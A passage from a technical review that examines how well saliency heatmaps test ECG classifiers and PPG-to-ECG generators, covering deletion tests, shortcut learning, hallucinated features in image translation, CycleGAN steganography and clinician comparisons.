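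According to the paper's text, only plain saliency passed in all six experiments. Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation gave the most weight to the R peak even when the network was predicting the height of the P or T wave, and Grad-CAM had a similar problem. According to the caption of the results figure, however, all the methods gave more weight to the QRS complex than to the wave in question. The text and the caption conflict on saliency but agree on Grad-CAM.

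Saliency had the most heat in the correct lead among the six limb leads, while the other two gradient-based methods did better in the six chest leads. Grad-CAM is at a disadvantage here because a network that slides its templates along the time axis usually mixes all the leads in its first layer, so a later layer has one value per moment rather than one per lead. Copying that value to all twelve leads gives each lead exactly 1/12 of the heat. A match between heatmaps of this kind therefore cannot show whether a generated twelve-lead ECG has a sign in the correct lead.

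The right answer is not entirely certain. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a network might use the R peak to locate the other waves in the beat, which would justify some heat there. A network could also use the height of the R wave as a clue, since people with tall R waves may tend to have tall P waves. Researchers could test this by changing the R wave in the recordings while leaving the P wave alone. If the predicted P-wave height changed, the network was using the R wave and the heatmap correctly highlighted it.

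### Why the two studies disagree

Grad-CAM may find the right beat but not the right part of it, which would explain both results. The resolution of the heatmaps supports this. ResNets usually shorten their input 32-fold before the last convolutional layer. If both teams' networks did so, Suh and colleagues' heatmaps would have had about 64 cells of 0.13 seconds each, with a typical beat covering six of them. Wagner and colleagues used 2.5 seconds of ECG at 100 samples per second, so their heatmaps would have had about eight cells of 0.32 seconds each. Their smaller network probably had similar cells. The P wave peaks less than 0.2 seconds before the R wave, so the two would often share a cell.

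Because of this limit, Grad-CAM could hardly have passed the P-wave experiments. Plain saliency does not have the limit because it gives one value per sample. Grad-CAM's failure on the T wave is more informative, because the T wave usually peaks far enough from the R wave to be in a different cell.

But resolution cannot be the whole explanation. Integrated Gradients also gives one value per sample, yet it failed Wagner and colleagues' test and did well on two of Suh and colleagues' three scores. Plain saliency had the opposite results, so the two studies' tests seem to measure different things.

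Suppose, for example, that a network predicts the height of the P wave, in millivolts, as 0.8 × *P* + 0.1 × *R* − 0.08, where *P* and *R* are the heights of the P and R waves. With *P* = 0.1 and *R* = 1, the prediction is 0.1, which is correct. A small change to the P wave affects the prediction eight times as much as the same change to the R wave, so plain saliency highlights the P wave. But deleting the P wave alone lowers the prediction by 0.08, while deleting the R wave alone lowers it by 0.1, so the R wave is more important by that measure.

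Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient multiply the gradient by the size of the signal, so they tend to favour tall waves. Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by the activations, which may also be strongest at the tall, sharp R wave. Favouring tall waves helps in a deletion test, where removing one makes a large difference, but hurts in a test where the correct answer is a small P wave. In Suh and colleagues' table, multiplying the gradient by the signal raises the degradation score from 0.346 to 0.875. Relevance propagation does not fit this pattern, because it favoured the R peak in one study but had a low degradation score in the other.

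The table sets out the main differences.

| | Suh and colleagues | Wagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect early beats | Predict the height of a wave |
| Where the heat should be | In the early beats | On one wave in one lead |
| Length of ECG | About 8 seconds, 1 lead | 2.5 seconds, 12 leads |
| Grad-CAM | Best of eleven methods | Too much heat at the R peak |
| Plain saliency | Poor | Best of four methods |

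Researchers who use heatmaps to check generated ECGs mostly need the kind of precision that Wagner and colleagues tested, because signs such as a long PR interval or a raised ST segment lie within a beat. Suh and colleagues' result is relevant to recordings where a few abnormal beats stand out from normal ones. It is harder to apply to atrial fibrillation, which affects the rhythm of the whole recording, or to bundle branch block, which usually widens every beat.

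Their choice of recordings also limits how far the result applies. They scored only recordings that the network classified correctly with more than 90% confidence, but classifiers used to check generators can be much weaker, like the one used to produce the PPGFlowECG heatmaps.

### Deleting the highlighted parts

A deletion test needs only a fair comparison, so it can be used even when the correct location is unknown. In *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, Brody, Yogeswaran and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate the size and pumping function of the left atrium from an averaged heartbeat. They set the most highlighted 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the beat to zero and measured how much worse the predictions became. They then deleted the same amounts at random, five times each. Deleting the highlighted parts worsened the predictions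 substantially more than random deletion did.

The highlighted regions were mostly in and around the P wave, which makes sense for a network that estimates the size of an atrium. This seems to contradict the idea that Grad-CAM cannot pick out part of a beat. The heatmaps may have been finer than usual, because the network's description doesn't mention shortening the signal before the last convolutional layer.

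But random deletion is easy to beat on an ECG, because much of a heartbeat is nearly flat and setting a flat stretch to zero changes little. Deleting the parts highlighted by a fixed map that always marked the P, QRS and T waves, whatever the network had learned, would probably also do more damage than random deletion. Comparing Grad-CAM with such a map would show whether it adds anything beyond marking the waves.

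Brody and colleagues also found that the heatmaps highlighted the second half of the P wave for the atrium's smallest volume and the first half for its largest. Their deletion test doesn't check this difference. Even with the shortest templates they tried, each value after four blocks of convolutions combines about 0.09 seconds of signal, roughly the length of a whole P wave. They caution that saliency methods cannot confirm whether a network uses features in a physiologically meaningful way.

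Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*. Their network classified single beats, and its confidence fell by 42.6% when they deleted the most important 20% of the signal, compared with 12.4% for random deletion. In the reverse test, restoring only the most important 30% brought back 91.3% of the original confidence.

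This comparison may also be unfair. A fifth of each 187-sample beat is about 37 samples, the length of a typical QRS complex, and 61.4% of the importance fell on that complex. Deleting the top 20% may therefore have amounted to deleting the QRS complex from every beat, which would make almost any ECG classifier less accurate.

The paper is not very reliable either. It doesn't specify whether the deletion figures are for Grad-CAM or for Integrated Gradients, which it also uses. It gives two different F1 scores for the same class of beats, and one sentence in its discussion appears to be a chatbot's comment on the draft.

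Deleting part of an image can also lower a model's confidence for reasons unrelated to that part's importance. Tahsin and colleagues judged that their heatmaps mainly followed the ECG traces rather than the background or margins. They then covered either the centre of each image, which contains most of the traces, or the border. Confidence fell by 0.599 when they covered the centre and by almost as much, 0.559, when they covered the border.

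The average confidence had been about 0.77 for correct predictions, so covering the border reduced it to roughly 0.2, less than the 0.25 of an even guess among four classes. The border may have contained useful parts of the traces, since Tahsin and colleagues had already cropped the margins. Or the covered pictures may have differed so much from the training images that the network could not classify them. Either way, the test does not support the impression the heatmaps gave.

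### Random maps as coarse as Grad-CAM

A fairer comparison uses random heatmaps that are as smooth as the real ones. Karimov and colleagues did this for their CT scans, in which they had divided the heart into four regions, each with its own network. The Grad-CAM heatmap for each image had only 4 × 4 cells, which the software stretched to 112 × 112 pixels. They made random maps by filling 4 × 4 cells with noise and stretching them the same way, and averaged the results over ten maps. They also compared the real maps with a smooth blob in the centre of the image, about as wide as the hot area in the real maps.

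For each region, they deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the prediction fell. They also did the reverse, adding pixels to a blurred image and measuring how fast the prediction recovered. Running both tests on four regions gave eight comparisons.

| Grad-CAM compared with | Significantly better | No significant difference | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred blob | 7 | 1 | 0 |
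| Random maps of equal resolution | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Grad-CAM beat the blob but did no better than random maps overall. The random maps must therefore generally have beaten the blob too, so beating it is weak evidence for Grad-CAM. If Karimov and colleagues had compared Grad-CAM only with the blob, they could have reported a clear success. For one region, Grad-CAM was significantly better than random maps at deletion but significantly worse at insertion.

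This result is more troubling because the network averages each channel before a single linear layer, and in that design Grad-CAM's values are exact contributions to the score. These contributions can still be a poor indication of which pixels affected the score, because each cell's value also depends on the image around it. Karimov and colleagues suggest that the cells were too coarse, since each spans a quarter of the image's width and height, and the hole in an infant's heart is smaller. They made no claim about what the heatmaps located.

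They got clearer results by covering part of the scan. They slid a small cube across each scan, replaced its contents with the average brightness and recalculated the prediction, using a network that received the whole heart. In children with the defect, covering three of the four places that physicians had marked changed the prediction 1.8 to 4.1 times as much as covering other tissue at the same distance from the centre. The fourth place showed no clear difference. These results show that a deletion test can find relevant anatomy in these scans, but not what the heatmaps should have highlighted, because the heatmaps came from different networks.

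The study is small, with 42 children in each group, and it used CT scans rather than ECGs, but its comparison would be easy to adapt to generated signals. Coarse maps can look alike by chance. If the three warmest cells in each of two 16-cell maps are chosen at random, the maps share at least one of those cells 49% of the time. A warm patch that appears in both a real and a generated heatmap may therefore be a coincidence. Random maps of the same resolution would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

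### Averaging heatmaps over many patients

Wagner and colleagues chose plain saliency as the most reliable of their four methods. To avoid relying on a few examples, they applied it to the 100 ECGs with the highest predictions for each of five classes. Within each class, they lined up the beats at the R peak and averaged both the signals and the heatmaps. They also calculated how much importance fell on each segment of the beat in each lead.

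The averages largely agreed with cardiologists' rules. For old heart attacks in the lower wall of the heart, both networks relied on the Q wave (the small dip before the R wave) in leads II, III, aVF and aVL. Cardiologists look for long, deep Q waves in leads II, III and aVF.

Using averages like these to compare real and generated ECGs would prevent anyone from picking a flattering pair, and would let the maps line up even when beats fall at different times. However, the 100 highest predictions are the clearest cases, so they may not represent typical patients. Lining up single beats also discards the rhythm, so the method is unsuitable for checking the irregular beats of atrial fibrillation.

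For left bundle branch block, the average heatmap highlighted the QRS complex in lead V1. But Wagner and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from such a map whether the width of the complex, the main sign of the condition, was important.

They answered that question with a different method, concept activation vectors. They collected ECGs with and without a wide QRS complex and trained a simple classifier to separate them using the activations of one network layer. This gave them a direction in the activations that corresponds to a wider complex. They calculated whether moving in that direction raised the network's score for bundle branch block. To rule out chance findings, they repeated this with 10 directions in each of 10 separately trained copies of the network. Both types of network consistently used QRS width.

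### How often researchers test their heatmaps

Wagner and colleagues report that Grad-CAM is the most popular saliency method for ECGs, and that researchers mostly use saliency maps to argue that a network follows the same rules as experts. They found that earlier papers rarely justified their choice of method or showed that it was suitable.

In *ECG-XPLAIM* (2025), Pantelidis, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues trained a network to detect several heart rhythm and conduction problems. They checked its accuracy thoroughly, using confidence intervals, significance tests, three competing networks and a second dataset. But their methods section describes only visual inspection of the heatmaps, for both correctly and wrongly classified recordings. They conclude that Grad-CAM revealed physiologically relevant parts of the ECG.

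A basic test would have needed little extra computation. The deletion test that Brody and colleagues used takes 24 extra runs of the network per ECG: one for each of the four amounts deleted, plus five random repeats of each. Researchers who compare real and generated ECGs would have to run it on both sets, because a generator can introduce artefacts that were absent from the classifier's training data. Heatmaps may therefore be faithful for real ECGs but not for generated ones.

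## Experiments on shortcuts and invented features

Even if heatmaps faithfully show what a classifier used, those for a real and a generated signal can match when the generator has lost the signs of a disease. The classifier may rely on a shortcut that the generator copied, or the generator may have added a convincing feature that the patient does not have. Researchers have produced both problems in experiments, mostly with images, and both could occur in ECGs generated from a pulse signal.

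### COVID-19 classifiers that relied on X-ray markers

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They had taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned. One dataset drew on 408 COVID-19 X-rays collected from scientific papers and websites, and on 112,120 X-rays from a US hospital. The other came from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

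The networks did well on new X-rays from the dataset they were trained on but lost half of their predictive performance on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler networks had the same problem, and it persisted when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, which gives every pixel a value. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

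To confirm that the letters mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first X-ray and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. When they instead swapped random patches of the same size, none of the 1,000 swaps lowered the first X-ray's odds by more, and only four raised the second's by more. These figures are for a single pair of X-rays, but such large changes leave little doubt that the letters affected the prediction.

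Saliency maps can therefore reveal a shortcut, though this one was easier to spot because the letters were visible, lay outside the lungs, and showed up on maps with a value for every pixel. Grad-CAM's coarser maps might have been less useful. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compared Grad-CAM with a finer gradient-based method on X-rays that a network had correctly classified as COVID-19. Both methods consistently highlighted areas the researchers considered clinically relevant, such as the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The finer maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations, which someone with only the Grad-CAM maps could easily have missed.

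One of the two studies treated heat around the heart as a sign of disease, but DeGrave and colleagues considered it a likely shortcut. They point out that radiologists do not routinely use the heart's outline to assess COVID-19, and they suspect that their networks used it as a cue to how the patient was positioned.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generator to make ordinary X-rays look like COVID-19 X-rays, and COVID-19 X-rays look ordinary. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as it should, but it also often added or removed side markers and changed the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the converted X-rays their new labels. The generator had learned the shortcuts as well as the signs of disease, because both distinguished the two groups of images. If it had learned only the shortcuts, heatmaps for real and generated X-rays could still have matched.

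Testing a classifier at a new hospital does not always expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from hospitals that were new to them. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network could gain accuracy at both by recognising men. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, which keeps accuracy high. In the planted-marker experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a network trained on marked pictures was right on 98% of test pictures with the marker but only 63% of those without it. An ordinary network scored 83.5% and 86.5% respectively, so a test on marked pictures alone would have made the network with the shortcut seem better.

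### When the examiner does not know what to look for

DeGrave and colleagues already suspected that their networks were using differences between the sources. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would also help someone without such a suspicion. They planted one of three cues in training images of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dogs: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, one network had to estimate the age category of the bones in hand X-rays, and only the images of children before puberty had the tag.

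They also checked whether each network had learned the cue. They added the cue to images that the network had placed in other categories and counted how many it then reclassified into the category associated with the cue. They classed a network as reliant on the cue if it reclassified more than 85% of the images this way, and as normal if it reclassified fewer than 10%.

Adebayo and colleagues tested four saliency methods, none of them Grad-CAM, and scored the maps by structural similarity. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the scores for the tag in hand X-rays.

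| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

If an examiner knows about the tag and tests an image that contains it, the maps highlight it, but they highlight it almost as much for a normal network that ignores it. So if a generator copied a hospital tag, the heatmaps could highlight the tag in both the real and the generated image whether or not the classifier used it.

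The last row simulates an examiner who does not know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this examiner to the problem. Their scores are not very strong evidence for that, because three of the four fall in their own range for weak similarity, which means the reliant network's maps did look different from the normal network's. However, an examiner would usually have no normal network for comparison. The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag, and the maps did not reliably reveal it even to an examiner who knew about it.

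They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a network that classified dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew that the network might rely on a misleading cue. Networks that relied on such a cue received a median rating of 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not participants knew about the possible cues. Normal networks received a median rating of 4 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps seem to have made people more doubtful of the faulty networks, but not enough to reject them. The median rating was 2 only among participants who knew about the cues and saw results from concept activation vectors.

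*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may work even for unknown cues. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who tried to learn how a biased image classifier made its decisions did significantly better with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a method that covers parts of the image. But none of the saliency methods helped people understand a network's mistakes on ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM can therefore help people notice a bias in some tasks, but a doctor might still miss an unfamiliar one in an ECG.

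Medical shortcuts are often less visible than a tag. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes networks that used the hospital where an X-ray was taken or the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, and others that used cues people cannot readily see. The equivalent in an ECG might be a particular machine's faint hum or filter, which affects the whole trace. If a classifier used the hum where it overlaps the QRS complex, the heatmap would highlight that complex and look plausible to a cardiologist. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and say it is unclear whether their findings apply to time series such as ECGs.

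*RoentMod* (2025) points out that experts have to look through large sets of saliency maps to find a shortcut, even when it is visible. Most papers about generators show only a few pairs. People can also alter heatmaps without changing a model's predictions.

Concept activation vectors did best in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment and were less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. But when *ICON decomposition* (2026) planted artificial microscope views and timestamps in photographs of skin lesions, the vectors flagged marks that the networks had never learned to use. This makes Wagner and colleagues' finding that their ECG networks used the width of the QRS complex a little less certain, since bundle branch block also changes other parts of the trace. Another way to test for a shortcut is to edit the suspected cue and see whether the prediction changes. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026)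 did this for attributes such as race in *AI alignment in medical imaging*. On synthetic data, their method caught 96.1% of biased models and wrongly flagged 22.0% of fair ones.

### Image translation that adds and removes tumours

Many generators train against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. If half of the real images contain tumours and none of the generated ones do, the discriminator can use this difference to help tell the two apart. The generator can then make its images harder to distinguish from real ones by adding tumours in the right proportion, even if it adds them to the wrong patients' images.

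Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* that image generators can invent features. They trained generators to convert one type of brain MRI scan, FLAIR, into another, T1. They used 1,700 image slices from a synthetic MRI dataset, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0% to 100% in 11 steps, and trained three types of generator at each step.

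CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired FLAIR and T1 images, showed the most dramatic changes. Half of its FLAIR training images always had tumours, and only the share of T1 images with tumours varied. As that share rose, a separate classifier labelled a larger share of the converted test images as having a tumour. A generator trained only on healthy T1 images removed tumours from patients' images, and one trained only on T1 images with tumours added them to images of healthy brains.

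The other two types trained on matched pairs of images. One had a discriminator that also received the FLAIR image. The classifier's labels for its output were steadier, but the errors in individual pixels still depended on the training set. The other had no discriminator and minimised the average pixel error. It was the least biased, but it could not convert tumours properly if its training set contained none.

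The classifier was right only 80% of the time, and training sets with no tumours or only tumours are extreme cases. But for some patients, the classifier correctly labelled the output of all 33 generators even though the size of the tumour changed with the training set. The tumour seemed to fade away when the generator had trained on few tumours, and it grew when the generator had trained on many. A heatmap could likewise stay in the right place while the size of the tumour, which matters for treatment, was wrong.

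If researchers have the true T1 image, they can compare its heatmap with that of the generated image, and a completely invented tumour may stand out. Without the true image, they can't use the heatmap to detect the invention, because the classifier can highlight an invented tumour just as it would a real one. Cohen and colleagues advise doctors not to interpret translated images directly, but they do not object to using them as extra training data.

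### Details hidden in a translated picture

CycleGAN trains two generators together, one for each direction of translation. To keep the output related to the input, it translates each image to the other type and back, and penalises differences from the original. A generator can keep this penalty low without showing diagnostic features in a form that people can see.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. A map leaves out most of the detail in a photograph. In one example, a white roof with black dots became a plain grey area on the map, but the dots reappeared in the right places when CycleGAN turned the map back into a photograph.

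The first generator had encoded the details in a faint pattern on the map, and the second had learned to decode it. Chu and colleagues found that random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as possible. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect, so most of the hidden information was in the fine texture. When the researchers added a tree to a photograph, the map changed far beyond the tree's location, so the information about a feature was not always stored where the feature appeared.

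The same could happen with medical images and diagnostic classifiers, though Chu and colleagues tested neither. A translated scan might look healthy to a doctor and still contain a faint trace of the patient's tumour. A classifier trained on such scans could learn to use that trace and get a high AUROC. The risk is greatest in a two-classifier comparison. In a one-classifier comparison, the classifier is trained only on real scans, so it would have no reason to learn the trace, though it might still react to it.

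Most descriptions of PPG-to-ECG generators do not mention any check for hidden patterns. Such a check is relevant to PPG2ECG because its training encourages generated ECGs to be consistent with the original pulse. Wang and colleagues use a simulator of the heart and circulation for this, which may leave less room for a hidden code than a freely trained second generator would. A simple check would be to add faint noise to both real and generated ECGs. If scores fell much more for the generated ones, the classifier might be using a hidden pattern.

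### Where a generated P wave comes from

A pulse signal does not record the P wave, so a model that generates an ECG from it has to add one based on what it learned from other people. *P2E-VQ* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows this most clearly because its system openly builds ECGs from other people's heartbeats. The system sorts each beat of the pulse into one of 4,096 shapes. For each shape, it stores real ECG beats that accompanied similar pulses in the training data, and it averages up to 100 of them. It then joins the averaged beats into a continuous trace.

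In the example that Wu and colleagues print, the averaged beat looks like an ECG, with a distinct R peak and a visible T wave. Apart from the timing of the beats, the only information from the patient is which of 4,096 pulse shapes each beat matches, which amounts to 12 bits per beat. Suppose that 95 of the 100 stored beats for one pulse shape have a P wave 0.1 millivolts high and five have none. The average then has a P wave of 0.095 millivolts, and every patient with that pulse shape gets it, including those who have no P waves.

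Wu and colleagues describe the result as a population-level ECG that is unsuitable for diagnosis. Over 561,910 beats, its average correlation with the patient's real ECG was 0.739. The correlation was still 0.479 when they used stored beats from a randomly chosen, wrong pulse shape. These beats were aligned using the real ECG, which a watch would not have. Even so, the comparison shows that a generator can get a fairly high correlation just because heartbeats resemble each other, especially in healthy people. *BeatFlow-ECG* (2026), which reconstructs ECGs for two mainly healthy groups, cautions that its results do not show that it can reconstruct atrial fibrillation or conduction abnormalities.

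Generators such as PPGFlowECG draw a new ECG each time instead of averaging stored beats, but this does not solve the problem. A junctional rhythm, for example, can be perfectly regular but often lacks normal P waves. Suppose that 80% of people with a certain pulse have normal P waves and the other 20% have a junctional rhythm without them. The generator cannot tell the two groups apart, so if it has learned the correct proportions, it draws P waves in 80% of the ECGs for each group. It then invents P waves for 16% of all the people (80% of 20%) and leaves out real ones for another 16% (20% of 80%).

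Nearly a third of the generated ECGs are wrong, even though each may look flawless and exactly 80% have P waves, as in the real population. A classifier trained on real ECGs cannot identify which P waves the generator invented. If P waves raise its score for a normal rhythm, its heatmap can highlight invented P waves as well as real ones.

Training can also bias a generator towards textbook heartbeats. The simulator that guides PPG2ECG builds each beat from P, Q, R, S and T components. Wang and colleagues fit the size of each component to data and use the simulator only as soft guidance, so the generator does not have to produce a P wave in every beat. It may still produce too many for patients with atrial fibrillation, which would be worth checking.

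### The limit on what the ECG can reveal

The data-processing inequality states this limit in general terms. Let *D* be the patient's diagnosis, *X* the pulse signal and *G* the generated ECG. If *G* depends on the patient only through *X*, then

*I*(*G*; *D*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Belhasin applies the inequality to PPG-to-ECG conversion. In the example, someone who knows the pulse should put the probability of a junctional rhythm at 20%, and this should not change when the generated ECG turns out to have a P wave.

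The inequality holds only if the generator receives no other information about the patient, such as age or an earlier ECG, and its random noise is unrelated to the patient. The patient must also be absent from the training data, because otherwise the generator might match the pulse to a memorised ECG and reproduce it.

The main reply to the argument is that the limit applies to knowledge about this patient's disease, not about hearts in general. A generator may have learned from thousands of recordings which pulses tend to accompany which ECGs, and that knowledge can help someone interpret the pulse.

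### Why a generated ECG can still help

Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that processing the data cannot improve a classifier that uses all the true probabilities. But a real classifier has to estimate them from limited examples, and processing can make that easier.

Their mathematical model has two classes of signals, each with *d* values and the same amount of random variation. The classifier averages the training examples in each class and assigns a new signal to the nearer average. With *N* training examples per class, its error rate is approximately

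*Q*( √*S* / √(1 + (1 + *d*/2*S*)/*N* + *d*/(4*SN*²)) )

where *S* measures how well separated the classes are and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. Turgeman and Tirer prove that there is always a way to reduce the number of values without reducing the separation, and that this lowers the error rate.

For example, with signals of 1,000 values, *S* = 4 and ten training examples per class, the formula gives an error rate of about 30%. If processing reduces the signals to 100 values and keeps the separation, the rate falls to about 10%. The processed signals contain no more information about the class, but they contain fewer irrelevant values. With unlimited training examples, the error rate would be about 2.3% with or without the processing.

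Researchers can learn this kind of processing from unlabelled data. The situation with PPG is similar, since they may have many paired recordings but few reliable diagnoses. The theorem shows that a higher AUROC after converting PPG into ECG would not contradict the inequality, but it covers a simple model and does not prove that this conversion is the right processing.

Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They consider their averaged ECG unsuitable for diagnosis, but adding it to the PPG raised a classifier's AUROC for recognising emotional arousal from 0.677 to 0.723. The AUROC fell to 0.633 when they gave the classifier ECGs from other test samples, so the benefit depended on the ECG matching the PPG. Duplicating the PPG features hardly helped. They ran these controls on only 15 people, and several of their other tests were small too.

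Belhasin proposes generating many ECGs from each pulse, classifying them all and averaging the scores. In the example with the junctional rhythm, about 20% of the ECGs would have no P waves, and the average would correctly indicate a 20% risk. A single ECG would hide this uncertainty by either showing a P wave or omitting it. Belhasin proves that the averaged score is the best possible if three conditions hold. The generator must produce ECGs in the true proportions for each pulse, the classifier must give the correct probability for each ECG, and the pulse must contain no information about the disease that is missing from the real ECG.

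In tests on 11 heart conditions, averaging worked better than classifying a single generated ECG or classifying the PPG directly, but real ECGs gave the best results. The dataset had no PPG recordings, so Belhasin generated them from the ECGs with another model. These generated recordings may contain more information about the ECG than real ones would.

A simpler reason doctors may benefit is that they learn to read ECGs and not PPGs. This could be why the cardiologists in Fang and colleagues' study detected atrial fibrillation more accurately when they saw a generated ECG alongside the pulse. But a familiar format can also mislead them. If a generator leaves out the P waves whenever the pulse is irregular, a cardiologist might treat the irregular rhythm and the absent P waves as two separate signs of atrial fibrillation, although the generator derived the second from the first. If frequent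 early beats had caused the irregular rhythm, the real ECG could have shown P waves that ruled out atrial fibrillation.

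## Studies with clinicians and the dispute over heatmaps as explanations

After a heatmap comparison, a person usually decides whether the highlighted areas make medical sense. Several teams have measured how closely heatmaps agree with experts, and one has tracked radiologists' eyes while they viewed real and generated X-rays. Researchers disagree about what heatmaps are good for, and most of the uses they defend don't involve approving a generator.

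### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

In 2021, researchers at Stanford University tested seven saliency methods on 668 chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart, as the reference. Because experts' outlines differ, three other radiologists outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. The researchers turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping the areas above a cut-off value. They measured its overlap with the reference by intersection over union, and also counted how often the heatmap's highest-valued point fell inside the reference outline.

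Grad-CAM generally did better than the other methods but worse than the radiologists. Its overlap was 24% lower than theirs on average, and its warmest point was inside the outline 29% less often than the point a radiologist chose. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76% lower. Grad-CAM had a higher overlap than the radiologists for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). The radiologists' scores were easier to beat for these findings because radiologists often disagree about where such areas end. In an earlier version of the results, their own overlap for atelectasis was only 0.12.

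The heatmaps did worst on findings that were small or had complex shapes. The researchers suspect low resolution is the cause, since Grad-CAM's 14 × 14 grid had to cover X-rays usually about 2,000 pixels wide. The heatmaps also tended to match the outlines better when the network was more confident, although the rank correlation was only 0.285. Heatmaps from a weak classifier, like the one used to check PPGFlowECG, may therefore be less reliable than these.

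Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight saliency methods with a much simpler map, made by averaging the areas that experts had marked in other patients' X-rays and used unchanged for every patient. They also trained networks specifically to locate the disease. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a map covers the marked area without extending beyond it. A perfect score is 1.

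| Map | Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of other patients' marked areas | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smooth Integrated Gradients, the worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Grad-CAM was no better than the average map for pneumothorax and worse for pneumonia. The average map contains no information about the patient's X-ray, so a heatmap can agree moderately well with experts just because a disease tends to occur in the same part of the chest. The average map would also be identical for any real X-ray and any generated one.

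XRAI's maps agreed best with the experts, but they failed a test in which Arun and colleagues randomised the network's weights. To pass, a method's maps from before and after randomisation had to differ at least as much as the maps of two different X-rays. Grad-CAM passed. The most plausible maps were therefore not the most faithful, so researchers have to test plausibility and faithfulness separately.

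Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice on the same real X-rays and compared the heatmaps. The structural similarity between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps was below 0.5 for pneumothorax and above 0.5 for pneumonia. Heatmaps from two separately trained classifiers could therefore differ this much even if the generated data were perfect.

*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) applied similar tests to X-rays of the arm. In the first report, Grad-CAM's maps were similar across separately trained networks but failed the randomisation test. Grad-CAM's results in these tests therefore depend on the images and the network, so researchers cannot assume that a pass on chest X-rays applies to ECGs.

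Three-dimensional scans seem to be even harder for Grad-CAM. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps from a network that classified whole scans. The radiologist judged that 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion and that none pointed to the lesion's core. Only one person rated the maps, and the paper promotes a competing method.

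### Why poor overlap is hard to interpret

When a heatmap does not match experts' judgment, it may misrepresent a network that is using the right area, or it may accurately show that the network is using something else. The Stanford researchers could not tell which was true of their results, and concluded that researchers should not rely on saliency methods to judge whether a network uses the right area.

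Their results for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, show the difficulty. The network detected these devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmap's warmest point fell on a device in only 36% of cases. Grad-CAM's cells may have been too coarse for thin tubes. The radiologists were also told not to outline ECG wires, which patients with such devices may often have. If the network had learned to rely on the wires, a faithful heatmap would have highlighted them and counted as a miss.

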